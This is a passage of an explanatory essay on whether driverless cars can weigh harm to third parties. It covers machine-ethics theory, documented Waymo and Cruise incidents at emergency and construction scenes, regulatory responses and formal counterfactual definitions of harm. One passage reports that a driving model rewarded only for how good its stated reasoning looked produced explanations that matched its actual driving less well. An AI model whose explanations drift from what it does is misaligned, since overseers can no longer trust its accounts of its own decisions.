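# Machine Ethics in Real Time: Can an AI System Weigh Harm to Third Parties?

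## What does it mean for a machine to weigh harm to others?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral considerations into the decisions of automated systems. It extends computer ethics, which covers how people use computers, to what machines do when no person approves each step. For example, the software in a driverless car does all the driving, and it drives among people who never agreed to deal with it. Those people are third parties. A third party is anyone the system's action affects who is neither its operator nor its passenger, such as a bystander, a patient or a firefighter.

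Fiction writers took up the problem before engineers did. Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s gave every robot three laws, in order of priority: never injure a human or let one come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, pointed out that the plots depend on problems with these laws. The laws conflict, people give competing orders, and a robot may know too little about human motives to apply a law sensibly. Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in print in 1987, and in 2005 researchers held a first symposium on how to implement it.

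Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) made the case for the field in *Why Machine Ethics?* Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, often on separate modules at separate companies, and they commonly cannot predict how the whole will act in a new situation. Careful design is therefore not enough, and at some point the machine has to assess its own options. Allen, Wallach and Smit also argued that an autonomous system that does harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that this does not protect the people it hurts. To limit harm, the system needs some representation of the harm it might do and has to use that representation when choosing how to act.

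As a working definition, a machine weighs harm to others if it has more than one option, estimates who might get hurt under each, how likely that is and how badly, and can change what it does based on those estimates. A car does this in a basic way when it brakes gently for a plastic bag because a truck is following close behind. An emergency brake that fires whenever an object comes too close prevents harm without weighing it.

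### Four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, and most later writers start from his distinctions. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor (2009) defined an ethical impact agent as any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security considerations built into its design, like an aircraft device that warns pilots when the ground is too close, or a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant facts in many different situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, of which a normal adult human is the standard example, can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (its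 thoughts are about something) and free will.

Moor thought that researchers should aim to build explicit agents, because implicit agents were too limited and full agents were out of reach, at least for the time being. His example of useful work for an explicit agent was distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. The machine would have to decide whom to help first, and might do so more fairly than the people in charge did. He also held that explicit agents act *from* ethical principles, whereas simpler machines only act *according to* them.

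Every driverless car is an ethical impact agent, and its collision avoidance makes it an implicit ethical agent. It is harder to say whether any is also an explicit one. Software that scores possible manoeuvres by the danger each creates for different people processes ethically relevant information, but it may have nothing we would call a principle. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and driverless cars seem to be such a case. The typology is still in use; Czyszczoń (2025) tested its value for regulators against the European Union's AI Act.

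### Written rules, learned priorities and combinations

Moor's kinds describe what a machine can do. Methods of building one are usually divided into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, following Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial morality* (2005).

In a top-down or rule-based design, people write the moral priorities down explicitly. The ambitious version encodes a whole ethical theory, such as utilitarianism (roughly, choose whatever produces the most welfare overall), and uses it to rank the options. Allen and colleagues saw this as difficult because philosophers' principles often imply incompatible actions, or none, and because the consequences of any action continue without limit, so no computer can add them all up. A more modest version treats ethics as a set of constraints on the program, including hard constraints that the system may never violate and soft ones that it may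 stretch for the sake of another goal. Allen and colleagues called the result "bounded morality", meaning that the machine behaves inoffensively as long as its designers predicted the situation.

A bottom-up or learned design infers its priorities from examples, human choices or rewards. The system tries out courses of action, or studies those of others, and training strengthens the behaviour that people approve of. Nobody has to state the principle in advance, but according to Wallach, such learning is slow and it is unclear what goal to set for it. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes the same choice for cars. Engineers could store a database of situations with a recommended action for each, which makes the car's priorities easy to inspect but leaves it with no suitable response to an event that nobody listed. Or they could train the car on scenarios in which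 people have scored the possible responses. The car could then respond to unfamiliar events, but it may be difficult to trace why it responded as it did.

A hybrid design combines written constraints with learned or simulated judgement. Engineers already take a similar approach to complex machines, which they tend to analyse from the top and assemble from the bottom.

The design a machine needs depends on how well its makers can foresee the situations it will face. In a simple setting, a designer can list every choice the system will meet and program a response to each, an approach Wallach called operational morality. When there are too many choices to list, as in city driving, the machine needs functional morality, which is its own capacity to assess a moral problem and respond.

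### How a driverless car decides

The driving software repeats four steps: perception, prediction, planning and control. In perception, a program uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify what is around the car, where it is and how it is moving. The software then predicts how other road users will move. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, says its software predicts many possible paths for each road user and accounts for differences in how cars, cyclists and pedestrians move. Next, the part of the software called the planner chooses the car's path and speed, typically from a set of trajectories, which are candidate paths with speeds for the next few seconds. Finally, the control step operates the steering, brakes and motor to follow the chosen trajectory. The cycle restarts as new sensor data arrive,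 so the car carries out only the first fraction of each plan before a new one replaces it.

If a driverless car weighs harm at all, it does so mainly in the third step, when it compares candidate trajectories. But the planner can only weigh what the earlier steps supply, so it gives no weight to a person whom perception missed.

The steps no longer correspond to separate programs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a fast component fuses the sensor data, a slower vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) interprets unusual scenes, and a shared decoder predicts what others will do and generates the car's trajectories. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks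 those that break a limit or risk a collision. This makes the system a kind of hybrid, but checking for collisions and legality does not amount to comparing one person's harm with another's.

Recent research systems run at roughly ten cycles a second. The driving model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) goes from camera images to a trajectory in 99 milliseconds, which its developers count as real-time. In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) generated 9.4 plans a second on a research vehicle's onboard computers, though these plans did not steer the vehicle. In *A look under our trunk* (2026), Waymo gives no rate but says its cars make decisions entirely on board and within milliseconds.

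"Real time" means that a decision must be ready before the next cycle begins. At 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a late decision, even a good one, applies to a street that has already changed. Deliberation takes up much of the available time. Alpamayo-R1 spends 70 of its 99 milliseconds writing a short explanation of some 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a version that skips the explanation needs only 29. A later and larger model from the same family took 717 milliseconds per plan, which *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduced to 151. General-purpose models are another one or two orders of magnitude slower. In *DrivingBench* (2026), such models drove a real Toyota Corolla that kept rolling while they computed. The median wait before a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for the fastest model, Astra, to 22.2 seconds for the slowest,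 Fable.

Some moral judgements can take longer than a tenth of a second. Waymo lets its fast component drive while the vision-language model, which the company calls too slow for real-time control, supplies hints. If a vehicle is burning ahead, the slow model can prompt the car to turn round or take another street, even if the lanes beside the fire are physically clear. A stationary car can wait dozens of cycles for such a hint, provided that standing still hurts nobody.

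### From the trolley problem to the street scene

The best-known thought experiment about choosing between harms is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people on the track ahead unless someone diverts it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. Anyone who considers only outcomes will divert it. Others object that diverting the trolley means killing one person, which is worse than letting five die.

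Allen and colleagues applied the case to driverless trains, and Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, applied it to cars. In Lin's version, a human driver is about to run over five pedestrians when the car's crash-avoidance system takes over, swerves, and kills one pedestrian on the right.

Lin had two main reasons for thinking that carmakers should care. First, some crashes are unavoidable, because a person or animal steps out too late, and hard braking is itself dangerous on a wet road or with a truck close behind. The car then needs a way to choose among bad outcomes. Second, people forgive a startled driver who swerves the wrong way because there was no time to think, but a programmer who sets the car's priorities perhaps a year before the crash doesn't have that excuse. The usual tool is a cost function, a formula that calculates an expected cost for each option from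 factors someone has to choose, so that the software can choose the option with the lowest cost.

In the trolley problem, however, the chooser knows exactly who will die on each track, whereas an automated car has to detect who is nearby and can only estimate what will happen to them. Goodall offered a case closer to ordinary traffic. An automated car is stopped at a crosswalk, and a distracted driver is about to hit it from behind. Moving into the next lane would be safest for its passenger, who would avoid a whiplash injury, but the other car might then hit a pedestrian.

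The same structure appears at an emergency scene, meaning a place where first responders (police officers, firefighters and ambulance workers) are working or which they are trying to reach. Driverless cars already meet such places on real streets. An invented example, the street scene, keeps the details fixed. A driverless car with one passenger waits at a red light, and an ambulance is stuck behind it. A police officer waves the car through. Across the next lane lies a fire hose under pressure, with two firefighters beyond it. The car has three options:

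- STAY: keep waiting at the light.
- GO: drive through the red light.
- SIDE: move into the next lane, across the hose.

STAY obeys the traffic signal but delays the ambulance, which harms the patient. GO clears the way, but if the officer's gesture was meant for somebody else, the car may carry its passenger into crossing traffic. SIDE also clears the way but risks damaging the hose and hitting the firefighters. Everyone here except the passenger is a third party, and some of them are out of sight. No sensor on the car will show how ill the patient is, or whether anyone in a burning building depends on the water in that hose.

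A rule-based car might choose GO by applying two written rules: an officer's signal overrides a red light, and cars do not cross fire hoses. A learned car would do whatever its training favours in similar scenes. A hybrid could use a learned model to interpret the officer's gesture and a written constraint to rule out SIDE.

If GO is right, even a very simple machine can produce the right act. For example, a car that drove off whenever it detected a waving arm would do so.

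Whether it can do so reliably in new cases is a much harder question, which one could test by varying the scene. The officer might be waving to the ambulance driver, or the crew might have shut off the water and begun to roll up the hose. Moor recommended gathering such evidence area by area, since a machine may decide well in some situations and badly in others. One can compare its decisions with those of people or ask it to justify them. He preferred justifications because people disagree so much about ethics. That preference looks less safe now than it did in 2009, because a persuasive justification can be poor evidence of what a machine will do. In *Alpamayo-R1*, rewarding the model only for the quality of its stated reasoning raised its reasoning grade from 3.1 to 4.5 but lowered the score for agreement between reasoning and driving from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency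 raised the agreement to 0.85, so the fault could be corrected.

Another question is whether the machine understands why an act is right or wrong and can use those reasons in a new case. Allen and colleagues set this aside as an engineering matter and asked only that machines act as if they were moral agents. Philosophers still dispute whether that is enough. In the street scene, a car would keep off the hose whether it understood why the hose matters or only had a large penalty assigned to driving over hoses.

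## What do driverless cars do at emergency scenes today?

Real versions of the street scene happen often enough that Austin, Texas, has logged problems with driverless cars since 2023. Most of the recent cases, there and elsewhere, involve Waymo, which ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In the best-documented case, in March 2026, driverless cars twice got in the way of ambulances responding to a mass shooting.

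### Austin, 1 March 2026

Shortly before 2 am on 1 March, a gunman opened fire near a beer garden on West Sixth Street. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others suffered injuries. City officials went through the emergency response at a meeting of two council committees on 29 April. According to the Austin Chronicle, they gave this sequence:

- 1:58 am: the first emergency call came in. Police, fire and ambulance crews were on the move within minutes.
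- About eight minutes later: a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which took another route.
- Minutes after that: firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets, but four or five Waymos stood in a line at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them.
- For several minutes: police officers and firefighters used hand signals to direct the cars south. The traffic light went through several cycles and the cars stayed where they were.
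- Finally: the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance (people elsewhere who answer the cars' questions or suggest what they should do), and the cars moved.

A bystander filmed the blockage on Nueces. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, the car was picking up a passenger nearby and stopped sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's staff. He got into the driver's seat about half a minute later, then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

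City officials found that this first blockage did not affect patient care or the overall response. The ambulance service told the Texas Tribune much the same within days of the shooting. So there is no evidence that the car on Nueces hurt anyone, though this is partly because the ambulance could take another route. The finding does not cover the line of cars at Guadalupe, and the Chronicle reports no separate finding on the ambulances that waited there.

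Waymo sent nobody to the April meeting. It told the Chronicle that it had already answered officials' questions and given them a detailed, confidential overview, including lessons learned and planned improvements to its emergency procedures. Waymo has made public its timing of the first blockage but has not publicly explained why the cars at Guadalupe stood still.

Police lieutenant William White told the meeting that driverless cars had struggled with people directing traffic since July 2023, and that they complied more with traffic signals than with officers. In the terms of the street scene, they tend to choose STAY. But if the light at Guadalupe went through several cycles, it was presumably green for the cars some of the time and they still did not go, so obeying a red light can't be the whole explanation. They may have treated the activity ahead as a blocked road or been waiting for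 guidance.

The cars probably should not have been there. Austin expects companies to set up a geofence, a virtual boundary their cars may not cross, about 1,000 feet (300 metres) around a major emergency scene. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, said the one Waymo set up that night was much smaller. If Waymo had set up a larger one sooner, at least some of the cars would not have had to interpret gestures.

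### A fire hose and a dragged pedestrian

The fire hose in the street scene also has a real counterpart. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in Austin's fire department, told the same meeting that a Waymo had entered a fire scene in October 2025 and backed over a hose line. Firefighters then filled the line with pressurised water, and the car was stuck. Holmes said this compromised the firefighters' tactics and safety. The hose was apparently empty when the car reached it, so a system that looked only for immediate danger might have missed the risk of later harm to people who needed the water.

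The most serious case predates all of these and did not begin as an emergency scene. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled towards the side of the road with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

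The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies, and its January 2024 report included an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was supposed to after that kind of crash. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them.

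The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually a stop, that a driverless car enters when it cannot continue. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He concluded, among other things, that a car needs an accurate picture of the scene after a collision, that a minimal risk condition is an inadequate strategy in complex situations, and that this car's automated response after the crash was too aggressive. The last point seems right, because a car that has just hit a person and has not located her can usually stay still without doing much harm, whereas moving might kill her.

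### What the regulators did in 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, wrote to developers on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions.

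It also rejected the common defence that emergency scenes are "edge cases", too rare or extreme for designers to have prepared for. This matters for the choice between designs because, although nobody can list every situation on a city street, designers can plan for standard equipment such as flares, cones and flashing lights.

The letter did not name a company or include figures. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* identified Waymo as the letter's obvious target and noted that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the problem, although it often does so for similar concerns. Waymo declined to comment.

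Waymo was already having trouble with freeway construction zones. Workers there, like responders at emergency scenes, rely on drivers to notice cones, signs and flashing lights. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In response, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means the company declares a safety defect and sends the cars new software. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

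The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explained in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews ahead can remove debris or clear a crash. The Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

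From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited their repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on ordinary streets.

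On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports from the recall documents that there were eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

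The other recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. A Waymo might stop for an officer's signal but then fail to stay stopped. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

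Press reports disagree about the size of these recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each, which appears to be the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the summer filing, so someone probably copied it from there.

### Why the cars failed

A driverless car can fail at an emergency scene in four ways, which roughly follow the steps of the driving software. It can miss the scene. It can detect the scene but misread it, for example by treating a gesture as meant for someone else. It can read the scene correctly but rank its priorities wrongly. Or it can choose the right manoeuvre but be unable to carry it out. The table sorts the cases by their most likely cause.

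| Case | Most likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix construction zones, April 2026 | Missed the scene | Waymo's filing with NHTSA |
| Bay Area construction zones, May 2026 | Ranked priorities wrongly, missed the scene, or both | The same filing |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | Misread the scene | Exponent's engineering analysis |
| Collision after an officer's signal, 2026 | Misread the scene | Press reports of Waymo's recall |
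| Fire hose, October 2025 | Missed or misread the hose, then could not leave | A fire official's account |
| Nueces Street, March 2026 | Could not finish a U-turn, or had conflicting priorities | Bystander's video |
| Sixth and Guadalupe, March 2026 | Misread hand signals, or ranked them too low | City officials' account |
| Interstate 280, November 2026 | Misread the traffic break, or ranked it too low | Video |

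The diagnoses in the first three rows come from people who had the car's data. The others are mostly inferred from how the cars behaved, which is weak evidence because different faults can produce the same behavior. For example, a car may stay stopped at a light because it doesn't recognize an officer's wave, or because it recognizes the wave but gives more weight to the traffic signal.

In its 2 July filing on the Bay Area incidents, Waymo wrote that its cars had entered the closed lanes because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing does not identify the other hazards, but it seems that at least some of the time the software was comparing dangers and ranking them wrongly. Waymo gave a similar explanation when some of its cars moved off past stopped school buses in autumn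 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

### Which of these are moral failures?

Wrong priorities are the clearest candidates for moral failure, because the software has the relevant facts, or at least estimates of them, and gives them the wrong weight. Engineers can correct the fault by changing which considerations take precedence, as Waymo said it did after the May incidents. "Moral failure" here means that the mistake lies in how the system trades one danger against another, and doesn't imply that the car deserves blame.

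If a car never detects the cones, its perception has failed, and it has not weighed harm to anyone because it has no estimate of who might get hurt. Programming the car with better moral priorities would not have helped, though one can still criticise the company for putting it on the road.

Misreading a scene is harder to classify because no perception system is certain. The software also needs a policy for what to do when it *might* be at an emergency scene, and a good policy depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Since Waymo's summer update, for example, its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which is a way of weighing harm even though it looks like ordinary caution.

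In both the Cruise crash and the collision after the officer's signal, the car lost track of someone who mattered to the decision, and then it moved. Better tracking would help, but so would a rule that the car stays still whenever a person it has just hit, or an officer who has just stopped it, may still be there. Cruise's car both misread the situation and had a bad policy for cases of doubt, and either fault alone might have done less damage.

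The car on Nueces could not finish a U-turn it had started on a street near a mass shooting. Such a failure is usually a practical problem, but a planner that gave weight to approaching ambulances might not have started the turn. Axios attributed the standstill to the car trying to do two things at once, which would make it partly a conflict of priorities.

The delay to a patient in an ambulance is the same whichever fault caused it. In its letter, NHTSA likewise treated a car that cannot deal safely with first responders as a danger to the public, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for deciding what to fix. The summer update improved both the recognition of construction zones and their priority over other hazards, yet at least 11 more incidents in closed lanes followed in October and November. Reordering the priorities was evidently not enough, either because the cars still did not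 recognise some of the closures or because the new order was also wrong.

### The crash record

The same cars have a very good record on crashes. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries. Potter quotes a more recent claim by Waymo of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

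These numbers are relevant to third parties, since pedestrians are the most obvious people to benefit from safe driving, but they are of little use for judging how the cars behave at emergency scenes. The car that blocked the ambulance on Nueces hit nobody, so the incident doesn't raise Waymo's crash rate, and it wouldn't have even if a patient had died waiting. The 2025 comparison also predates the freeway service, which began in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

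Ordinary safe driving can make a collision less severe. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run into the road from behind a tall SUV, and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using a model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that estimate is right, a human-driven car of the same weight would have had more than five times the kinetic energy at impact, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

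The car did not have to choose between victims. Detecting the child quickly and braking hard helped the child, and would have been the right response under any moral theory. The car's earlier decision to travel at 17 mph is more open to question, because it was beside a school at drop-off time with other children nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own. Choosing a speed before anyone appears also involves weighing harm to third parties, and is probably far more common than choosing whom to hit.

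### What incident reports cannot show

Austin's log had 230 entries when the Tribune reported on it in March 2026 and 248 when the Chronicle reported on the April meeting. The entries include collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that did not follow police directions. People submit the reports, and the city does not independently verify them. The increase might mean the cars were performing worse, more cars were on the road, or more people were reporting problems after the video from Nueces.

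Even a verified count of incidents has to be compared with how much the cars drove. Waymo's recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, and its recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488. If each car drove as much as before and behaved the same way, the number of incidents would still have risen by nearly half. The comparison the Tribune offered in the cars' favour also leaves out mileage. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 vehicle crashes in 2024, and the city recorded two that involved a self-driving car. Without the miles driven by each group, these figures don't show which was safer. The recorded number of self-driving crashes also varies by source, as the Tribune counted just under two dozen in federal records for the same year.

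Comparing driverless cars with human drivers at emergency scenes would require knowing how often each gets in responders' way, as a share of encounters. Human drivers also block ambulances, which is why there are penalties for it. Neither the log nor NHTSA's letter includes such a rate, and a car that pulls aside properly for an ambulance is unlikely to appear in an incident report. Driverless cars may therefore obstruct responders less often than people do, or much more often.

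Even without a denominator, the reports show that the failures come in groups. Four or five cars stood still at one junction in Austin, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake, whereas a human driver who misunderstands an officer is usually followed by one who understands. At Guadalupe, the repeated mistake left a line of driverless cars with the ambulances behind them.

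## Can harm to bystanders and responders be defined and measured?

When Austin's officials found that the first blockage had not affected patient care, they were comparing what happened with what would have happened if the car had not been there. The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, uses the same comparison. Under this account, an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it.

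This account has two well-known problems. The first is preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before another thief, Eve, would have taken them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the account implies that Alice did not harm him. The second is failing to benefit. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob some golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the gift, so the account implies that she harmed him, even though she owed him nothing.

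*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues that machines need a formal definition of harm because they have no informal sense of it to fall back on. It adds that regulators already rely on the word, which appears more than 25 times in the draft of Europe's AI Act. The paper is replying to the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions.

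### Worse off than what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, used the comparative account to quantify harm. They compare an action with a chosen default action. The harm to a person is the utility (a score for how well off someone is) they would have had under the default action minus the utility they actually got, or zero if the difference is negative. When outcomes are uncertain, they average this harm over the possibilities.

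Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered on their own.

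Maximising average utility misses this difference, since it lets a unit of benefit cancel a unit of harm. Richens and colleagues therefore give harm extra weight, which can reduce harm with little loss of benefit. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit to symptoms by only 2%. They also proved that a system whose objective depends only on actions and outcomes, not on what would have happened otherwise, will choose needlessly harmful actions after certain changes in its environment, even if it retrains in the changed environment. This result is a reason for caution about learned designs, although it assumes their definition of harm.

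The default action also distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. Alice's default is to keep her own golf clubs, so keeping them harms nobody. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, her default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. In the preemption case, Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of Alice's theft and ignore that it stopped Eve.

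Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. They say an act harms a person if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms the person if it also meets a third:

- H1: the person ends up below the default utility.
- H2: the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

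"Caused" refers to actual causation, a concept from Halpern's earlier work. We test for it by changing the act while keeping some other facts as they were. Eve did not in fact steal the clubs. If we hold that fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob still has his clubs, so Alice caused the loss.

The default utility can depend on custom. A waiter who gets no tip has arguably been harmed in the United States, where he could expect one, but not in a country where people don't tip, even though the causes and the money are the same.

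### The car that hit the fence

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to an automated car on a highway. The car detects a stationary car ahead and would hit it in eight seconds. Its software assumes that Bob, the man at the wheel, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and Bob gets hurt. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The default utility is 1.

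In the maker's model, the car could either swerve into the fence or do nothing. Bob's utility was 0.5, which is below the default, so H1 holds. To test H2, we remove the swerve but hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car. Bob's utility is then 1, so the swerve caused 0.5 rather than 1, and the car harmed him. But H3 fails, because doing nothing would actually have led to a utility of 0. The maker can therefore admit to harm and argue that it was justified.

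Bob adds a third option, in which the car alerts him. He believes he would then have steered round the stationary car and ended up at 1. Compared with that option, the swerve also meets H3, so the car strictly harmed him.

Bob and the maker agree on the utilities and on what happened. They disagree about which options the car had and how well Bob would have driven. The measure of Richens and colleagues leads to the same dispute. If the default action is to do nothing, the swerve caused no harm and a benefit of 0.5, but if the default is to alert Bob, the swerve caused a harm of 0.5.

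The definition is not meant to settle this, but it does help identify what to examine. A company decides what its car's software can do, so if it assessed the car only against the options it had built in, it could game the result by building in fewer options, which could make the car look less harmful.

### Does a stationary car harm the patient?

Suppose a stationary car blocks an ambulance, and the patient's utility is 1 if the ambulance gets through at once and 0.9 if it has to wait (both numbers are invented). If the default action is to stay put, a car that stays does no harm and merely fails to help. If the default action is to make way, it does a harm of 0.1. Under the other definition, the car likewise does no harm if the patient's default utility is 0.9, and a harm of 0.1 if it is 1.

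The law generally requires drivers to make way for an ambulance that is using its lights and siren, so making way is the natural default for comparison. Richens and colleagues treat medical duties in the same way. If a doctor leaves a patient untreated against clinical guidelines, they compare this with giving the treatment. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, they compare this with doing nothing and find no harm. A car on the road is like the doctor because it is required to act.

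The duty only covers what a driver can safely and lawfully do. In the street scene, if a car at a red light has nowhere lawful to go, STAY is arguably the default. Once the officer waves it through, the default becomes GO. If other vehicles box the car in completely, H2 fails because no alternative would have let the ambulance through, so the car does no harm however long it stands there.

The two definitions give different results for outsiders. A default utility is set for the patient, so the same default applies to everyone who could have helped. An empty driverless car parked around the corner, for example, might have been able to fetch a defibrillator. If the patient's default is to get help in time, the car harmed the patient by staying parked. Richens and colleagues make a similar objection with a case in which Eve robs Bob, but would not have dared to if Alice had given him a golf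 club. Alice seems to have failed to benefit Bob, yet she meets this definition of harming him. A default action is set for each agent, so Alice and the parked car can have different defaults from Eve and the car in the ambulance's path. Separate defaults seem to suit traffic better, because road users have different duties.

Beckers and colleagues point out that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent who takes that action can never do harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines would have harmed nobody, even if the patient had a terrible allergic reaction. The same would be true of a car that makes way as the law requires and hits a cyclist. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should depend on the question, and that in the doctor's case it should be no treatment. That is reasonable, but it means that a driverless car needs at least two defaults: making way, to measure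 the harm of its delays, and staying put, to measure the harm of its movements.

Harm is also hard to measure when a line of cars blocks the way, as at Guadalupe. If no single car could have cleared the way by moving, none of them made a difference alone, and measuring each car separately gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues allow several acts to form one cause, so the cars' stops together caused the delay. Richens and colleagues allow a default policy as well as a default action, so their measure could also be applied to the whole fleet. Treating the fleet as one agent makes sense because the cars all run the same software.

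### Circular rankings and unseen outcomes

A planner has to rank many options, and some ways of counting harm don't rank them consistently. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented example about tuberculosis. The rule is to switch to a new treatment if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. By that rule, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment, so the rule also favors switching from weak antibiotics back to no treatment. A planner that compared trajectories in pairs by this rule could keep switching between them without settling on one.

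The circle arises because the rule changes the default for each comparison and ignores how much better or worse off people are. If the default is fixed and harms are measured by size, every option gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which also avoids circular rankings but no longer distinguishes a treatment that kills patients from one that fails to save them.

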